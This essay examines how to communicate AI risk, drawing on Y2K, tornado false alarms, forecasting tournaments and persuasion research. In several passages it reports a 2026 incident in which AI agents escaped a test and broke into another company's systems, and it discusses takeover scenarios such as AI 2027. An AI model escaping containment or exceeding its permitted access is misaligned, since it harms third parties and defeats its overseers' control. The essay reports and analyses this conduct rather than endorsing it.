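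The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the money spent on Y2K repairs was wasted, because countries and small businesses that had done little also had few serious problems. Italy and South Korea are common examples. This is the best evidence against the repairs, but the comparison is unfair because countries that did little often depended less on old computer systems, and they could use software that American suppliers had already corrected. A small shop could also fix its till after it failed, while a bank could not recover so easily from corrupting millions of accounts.

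Before Y2K, banks, telephone companies and other large users probably needed to repair their central systems, while many others probably paid for checks they could have skipped. Nobody can say exactly which work was necessary, because no one ran a controlled comparison of repaired and unrepaired systems. But people who remember Y2K as a simple false alarm are counting at least some successful repairs as evidence against the warning. If they do the same with other dangers, they will think warnings are less reliable than they are.

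### Whether false alarms destroy trust

Tornado warnings offer the best evidence of how people respond to repeated false alarms, because the US National Weather Service issues many of them and records which were right. About three quarters are false. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in areas with a higher share of false alarms, even after allowing for other differences. When that share was one standard deviation higher, a typical gap between areas, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher.

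That suggests people stop taking shelter after too many false alarms, but the study counted casualties and didn't observe what anyone did. In *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and the actual share of false alarms in their county did not predict whether they said they took protective action. People may exaggerate their caution in a survey, so this doesn't refute the casualty figures, but it makes it less likely that most residents keep track of false alarms and stop trusting warnings as a result.

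Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested the effect in a laboratory study, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015). Participants decided each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads or risk a large penalty if the roads froze. Those given advice with more false alarms followed it less and made worse decisions. But reducing false alarms below a moderate level brought no significant improvement, so trust seems to suffer mainly when false alarms are very common.

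Ignoring advice that is often wrong can be sensible, but the participants did it even when it left them worse off. The same could happen with technology, where the feedback is much worse. A tornado warning is proved right or wrong within about an hour, and the same agency issues the next one. Warnings about technology may take decades to settle, and they come from many largely unconnected people. Someone who remembers the year-2000 problem as a hoax may distrust an AI researcher who was a child at the time. There would be better reason for doubt if the researcher, or others using the same methods, had already made several failed forecasts.

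### AI as a normal technology

The most developed case for expecting slow change is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they think people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

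Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish new AI methods from the products built on them, and both from the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Better methods can appear suddenly, but the later steps take time. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until they redesigned their buildings and reorganised work around the motors. Many Americans were already using generative AI in August 2024, but Narayanan and Kapoor put this use at only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

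Safety concerns also slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors having spotted the illness first. Such failures give hospitals a good reason to wait. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could not let them learn from millions of crashes, as a chess program learns from millions of lost games.

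This is a reasoned forecast, and someone who shares it could accept every AI test score in the news and still expect work to change slowly. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the pair's September 2025 restatement, argues that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it, so society has many chances to intervene. According to O'Reilly, Narayanan doesn't expect even recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, to be an exception.

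Critics reply that AI differs from the technologies in the comparison. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's claims, the first being that advanced AI will spread slowly. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, a capable enough AI system could plan the new way of working, write the software and train the staff. That would remove some of the delays, though regulators would not approve medical devices any sooner. In *AI is not normal technology*, the blogger oliviahelens grants that the job market will probably still be recognisable in 2035. She objects that a change can begin gradually and still be unprecedented, so slow adoption doesn't prove that AI is comparable to electricity.

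The hacking incident of summer 2026 is a more concrete problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, because it happened during a test, before any customer had deployed the agents for that purpose. Slow adoption of AI by hospitals and factories doesn't protect against an accident in a laboratory. The incident shows that developing AI can cause harm directly, though it doesn't prove that AI will escape control, since the attack ended without a catastrophe.

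Learning from failure also requires being able to recover from it. Hospitals could correct the sepsis program or stop using it after it failed, but Grey and Segerie point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) that nobody could make such corrections after an existential catastrophe. A record of technologies that people survived is therefore good evidence about how fast factories change but much poorer evidence about whether a new technology could kill everyone.

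Narayanan and Kapoor keep these questions apart. In a later Knight First Amendment Institute post, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they note that their argument about jobs is based on slow adoption, while their argument about misuse is based on resilience, meaning defences spread across society. They oppose restricting who can have powerful AI because this relies on a single barrier that might fail. But they want governments to invest heavily in resilience now, and warn that those that don't may be forced into harsher and less effective measures later.

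## What this implies for communicating AI risk

Even people who expect AI to change work slowly may want governments to prepare for its dangers now, but they have to convince others who see no need. Most warnings are based on the assumption that doubters lack facts and will change their minds once they learn them. Researchers in science communication call this assumption the deficit model, usually when criticising it.

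Dan Kahan and colleagues tested whether ignorance causes doubt about climate change in *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy on Perceived Climate Change Risks* (2012), a survey of 1,540 American adults. If it did, people who knew more science and were better with numbers should have worried more. They worried slightly less, and the gap between people with opposing political outlooks was widest among those who were good at both. This finding may not apply to AI, because Americans had by then argued about the climate along party lines for years, whereas majorities in both parties think AI is developing too fast.

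### Months of argument about extinction

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, also tested whether informed people could persuade each other. Experts and superforecasters exchanged arguments for four months, and the organisers offered bonuses for persuasive ones. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

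Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because a wrong forecast for 2100 would not embarrass them any time soon. The strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other participants were.

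Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the institute's announcement, one recalled working with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

A smaller project in the spring of 2023 removed some of these obstacles. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading, writing and video calls between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12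 percent. The worried group's median was still more than 160 times the sceptics', and many participants did not attribute their changes to the project's arguments.

A lack of facts is a poor explanation for the disagreement, because the worried and sceptical groups could each summarise the other's case well. Both also thought it very likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group reasoned from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. A new benchmark result is easy to reconcile with either view, and questions about AI's progress on many abilities were not among those that divided the groups most.

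The deadlock may be evidence against the worried side's view. One reader of the results argued that if a long argument fails to persuade people chosen for their accuracy, it probably isn't strong enough to outweigh the poor record of long arguments about the future. However, superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about the next two years or so. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute's later scoring of the tournament, found no link between participants' accuracy on the questions settled by then and their views on long-term risk.

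People who have heard little about a danger seem easier to persuade. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the book's argument. The physicist Greg Kestin questioned and challenged him for about 35 minutes, then the audience asked questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared anonymous polls taken before and after the event. Among the 89 people whose responses they could match, the average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

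| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The deficit model looks better here, since those who knew least changed most. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and people may feel they ought to agree with a speaker they have just heard. There was no comparison group, and the fall among experts comes from two people. The second poll came straight after the event, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

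Facts can also persuade people with firm beliefs if the facts address their own reasons for believing. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans explain to a chatbot why they believed a conspiracy theory, and the chatbot responded to the evidence each person gave. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This approach may be harder to apply to beliefs about the year 2100, because there are no known facts yet to refute them, as there are for most conspiracy theories.

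### Vivid stories and real incidents

Campaigners often try to make an abstract danger easier to imagine by telling a detailed story. The detail can mislead people through the conjunction fallacy, in which a longer story seems more likely than a shorter one that it contains. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman report that one group of professional forecasters gave a break in US-Soviet relations an average chance of 0.14 percent, while another group gave 0.47 percent to the same break together with a Russian invasion of Poland.

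Students made the same mistake about a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. They put the chance of such a flood somewhere in North America at 2.2 percent, and the chance of an earthquake in California causing one at 3.1 percent. California is in North America, so the second event can't be more likely than the first. The earthquake made the flood easier to believe in by giving it a cause.

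The best-known detailed story about AI is *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. It describes, month by month, how a fictional company uses AI to speed up its research until it has systems far beyond human ability. In one ending the AI kills humanity, and in the other people slow AI development and keep control. A reader who finds the plot convincing because each step leads naturally to the next may be making the students' mistake.

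El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, examines the argument behind such warnings step by step. In that argument, AI first improves itself explosively, then becomes far more intelligent than people, and then turns out to have lethal aims. If each step had a 70 percent chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all three would be 0.7³, or about 34 percent. This method can understate the danger, because AI might also cause a catastrophe without first improving itself explosively. El Louadi also overstates what *AI 2027* claims. Despite its second ending, he describes it as asserting that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade.

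Someone who uses a scenario can say that it is one example among many and give a probability for the general claim rather than for the specific story. Using counts of people instead of percentages may also help. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had a heart attack. Sixty-five percent of respondents gave a higher figure for the second group, even though it is part of the first. When the question asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25 percent did.

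Stories help people think of harms they would otherwise miss. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) sorted the harms that participants named into 17 types. Among people who had no story, three types (worse health, loss of services and loss of privacy) made up 79 percent of the answers. Measured by Shannon entropy, the variety of answers was equivalent to about 5 equally common types without a story, 8 with a story, and 13 when participants also discussed it. The result is a good reason to use stories when planning for harm, but it doesn't show that people judged the likelihood of any harm more accurately.

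People can judge a real incident without estimating a chain of probabilities, because it has already happened. The sceptics in the 2023 project said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds more than theory would. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that many members of the public respond similarly. In a dial test, participants listen to a message and turn a dial to show how they feel about it. The first script, in July 2026, cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. It convinced liberals fairly well, but not conservatives. In August the script instead described how OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Participants then found catastrophic risks much more plausible, and many were horrified.

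These were focus groups, and Engagious gives no sample size. Engagious also changed other parts of the script, for example by admitting that the risks sound like science fiction, so the incident may not account for the whole improvement. Most participants had not heard of the hacking, which may explain why the hacking barely changed the national poll results.

### Jobs, children or extinction

Campaigners also have to decide which harm to talk about. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans to learn which would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about extinction came last.

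This method produces a ranking, so one theme had to come last even if all six were persuasive. It also can't show whether any message changed an opinion. The mental health results suggest that three messages are too few to represent a theme. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered that theme's score, and badly chosen messages could have done the same for extinction. The researchers work for campaign and policy groups that want more public pressure on AI, though the result doesn't obviously suit people who worry about extinction.

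Other critics think warnings about extinction distract from the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on public discussion of risk, quotes a *Nature* editorial that called such narratives "not constructive". Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, either about existential risk, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read none.

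The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. These increases are 6 or 7 percent of the scale's range. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was borderline significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People in that experiment thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

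Worrying about one danger therefore doesn't seem to make readers worry less about others. Governments and foundations have fixed budgets, however, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the objection largely unsupported, because attention to present harms has held steady or grown while people debated extinction. That is useful evidence, but attention might have grown faster without the debate.

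### Fear and something to do about it

A frightening message may make people act or avoid the subject. Trippenbach and colleagues expect talk of extinction to make people avoid it, and cite terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people cling to their existing beliefs. The theory is a weak basis for this prediction, because Richard Klein and colleagues found no effect when they repeated one of its standard experiments with more than 2,000 people in 21 laboratories for *Many Labs 4* (2022).

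Research on older dangers also suggests that fear can work. *Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined 127 articles with 27,372 participants. Frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations relative to comparison groups, and the researchers found no circumstances in which they backfired. The effect was 0.43 when a message also told people that they could do something effective, and 0.21 when it didn't. If someone who saw a frightening message were paired at random with someone who didn't, the first person would show more of the intended change in about 62 of 100 pairs when the message included that information, and in about 56 when it didn't.

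Many of these messages concerned diseases and accidents that people can do something about themselves, for example by giving up smoking or having a medical test. Individuals can't protect themselves from an AI disaster in this way. The nearest equivalents are political, such as writing to a representative, and a campaigner can't honestly promise that a letter will work. This is a problem because Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok found in *Threatening Communication* (2013) that threats changed behaviour only when people felt able to act. Their analysis used only a handful of experiments, but it gives campaigners a reason to follow the threat with something people can do.

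### What experts agree on

Telling people that scientists agree mostly changes what they think scientists believe. In *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (2022), Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined the results of 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines. Consensus messages raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations, but their own belief in the facts by only 0.12.

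Climate communicators can truthfully say that about 97 percent of climate scientists think humans are warming the planet, but AI researchers have no comparable agreement about extinction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Researchers also dispute the surveys that try to measure expert opinion. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven says he regrets taking part in one because it asked about extinction without specifying how AI would cause it. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies that it is important to know whether most researchers consider the risk a concern.

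An accurate message would say that many leading researchers take the danger seriously and others dismiss it. Serious disagreement can justify precautions, just as most people wouldn't board an aircraft if its engineers disagreed about whether the wings were safe. The Engagious groups are the closest thing to a test of such messages about AI. But the participants heard from three company heads, so conservatives may have distrusted those speakers rather than expert opinion in general.

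### Comparisons with the early internet

Comparing AI to the early internet quickly conveys that a clumsy product can improve and spread. But listeners may also conclude that AI's critics will look foolish and that engineers will be able to fix whatever goes wrong.

In *Seeing the Past in the Present* (1981), Thomas Gilovich showed that irrelevant resemblances to past events can sway people's judgment. He gave political-science students a description of an invented international crisis. Some versions included small reminders of the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars, and others included reminders of Vietnam, such as refugees in small boats. Students who read a version with Second World War reminders recommended stronger intervention, although the refugees' transport had nothing to do with the decision.

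Anyone who compares AI to the internet should therefore say which point the comparison supports and name an important difference between the two. For example, a speaker who cites Clifford Stoll's complaints about the Web to show that engineers can fix a product's faults could add that this example isn't evidence about whether AI is safe.

### Belief, concern, policy and action

A message can change what people believe, how much they worry, which laws they support or what they do, but changing one doesn't guarantee changing the others. In Engagious's first round, participants supported six policies, such as requiring AI companies to report incidents, whether or not they feared future catastrophes. Conservatives distrusted "more regulation" in general but accepted particular rules. A campaign for incident reporting may therefore not need to convince people that AI could cause extinction.

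Survey respondents can support a policy without giving anything up, however. Trippenbach and colleagues found that AI ranked below war, climate change, unemployment and mental health as a problem in a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. People in their focus groups cared about jobs but rarely thought of political action to protect them, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. This is in some tension with the message test, in which jobs ranked first as a reason to act.

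People often do not act on their intentions. In *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006), Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing what people intended to do. Intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations on average, but behaviour by only 0.36. Kestin and Soares asked about beliefs and priorities, and Hoes and Gilardi's main findings concern risk ratings, so neither study shows whether people acted. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a trial that ran in June 2026, randomly assigned participants to different videos and recorded their expectations about work, their support for regulating AI and whether they signed up for training. It can therefore show whether beliefs, policy support and behaviour change together.

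### Rewriting a warning

Many warnings about AI sound roughly like this:

> AI is advancing exponentially, and experts warn that it could have catastrophic consequences. We must act before it is too late.

A more informative version could read:

> AI may cause a disaster by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, perhaps through an error in a power grid or a cyberattack. In a 2026 survey, the typical AI expert put the chance of such a disaster at 62 in 100, although nobody has a proven record of forecasting so far ahead. Shortly after the survey, in the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers. The attack caused no catastrophe, but it showed that AI agents can get past their limits. Since 2023, the length of the computer tasks that the best AI models can complete on half their attempts has doubled about every four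 and a half months, so rules for today's models may soon be out of date. Governments could require AI companies to report dangerous incidents, as airlines already must. You can ask your representative to support such a law.

The new version begins with a claim that can be checked against events. In the old version, "catastrophic consequences" might mean lost jobs or the end of humanity, and "could" covers almost any probability. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent recalled a report that called an invasion of Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on that wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from about 20 to 80 percent.

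The example of the escaped agents gives readers evidence that doesn't depend on trusting an expert. The next sentence describes how the attack ended, because a reader who learned that later might think the writer had hidden it. The incident supports the claim that agents can break into systems they should leave alone, but it doesn't show that a disaster is likely, so the warning also needs a forecast.

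The 62 percent is the median expert forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey. The experts most often expected such a disaster to come from errors that AI introduced into essential infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. They gave an even chance that the disaster would come by 2035 if it came at all. That implies roughly a 31 percent chance by 2035 (0.62 × 0.5), which could be used in warnings for readers who find 2050 too distant. The figure is approximate because it multiplies two medians.

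"Exponentially" doesn't specify a speed, so the new version of the warning gives a doubling time, which people handle better than a growth rate. The doubling time comes from METR's time horizons, which doubled about 7.7 times in the 35 months to February 2026. The warning includes no claim that this will continue.

The last two sentences replace "we must act" with a law and something the reader can do about it, as recommended in the research on fear. Someone who opposes the law can still accept the rest of the warning. A reporting law would not prevent every disaster, so the text doesn't include that claim.

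The new warning leaves out extinction, which needs a separate claim with its own evidence and a much less certain probability. It is also several times as long as the original, and some readers will stop after the first sentence. No one has tested whether it persuades more people.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Telling people who reject such a warning that they are biased will probably not persuade them. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross had students compare themselves with their classmates, and most rated themselves better than average. The students then read that people commonly overrate themselves. Only about a quarter of those who had rated themselves above average admitted that the bias might have affected their answers, while most insisted that their ratings were accurate. A person who says that AI will not take her job is more likely to listen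 to evidence about her job than to an explanation of motivated reasoning.

A warning can also damage trust if it is too precise about something its author doesn't know. Repeated false alarms can damage trust too, and so can a single confident mistake. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues tested the effect of a confident mistake on mock jurors in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007). Jurors at first found a witness more believable if she was sure of everything. Once they learned that she had been wrong about a detail, they preferred a witness who had made the same mistake but been less sure of it.

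Many people who know only the title of *AI 2027* will probably treat 2027 as a deadline, and may dismiss later warnings if the year passes without the predicted events. Kokotajlo and colleagues have explained that they considered 2027 roughly the single most likely year, but did not think the events were more likely than not to happen by then. Giving a range does little harm by comparison. In *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues ran experiments with 5,780 people and found that numerical ranges reduced trust in the figures only slightly.

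A campaigner who knows how people misjudge risk can correct their errors, for example by giving a doubling time, or exploit them. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot, and acknowledge that the availability heuristic leads people to think such deaths are more common than they may be. They still recommend vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be", because such stories get public attention.

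The death was real, and a campaigner can tell the story honestly by adding what is known about how often such things happen. A campaigner who deliberately leaves that out makes the audience's estimate less accurate in order to win its support. A campaign also has more to lose from being caught than an advertiser does, because it asks people to trust its account of a danger they can't check. That weighs against defending the omission because the stakes are high and companies advertise AI with equally selective stories.

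Trippenbach and colleagues also want to use concern about jobs and children to build demand for rules that would reduce the risk of catastrophe. This can be honest if the rules would also protect children and the campaign is open about their other purpose. Parents would have good reason to feel used if they supported a law after hearing about the teenager's death and learned only later that its sponsors were mainly worried about extinction.
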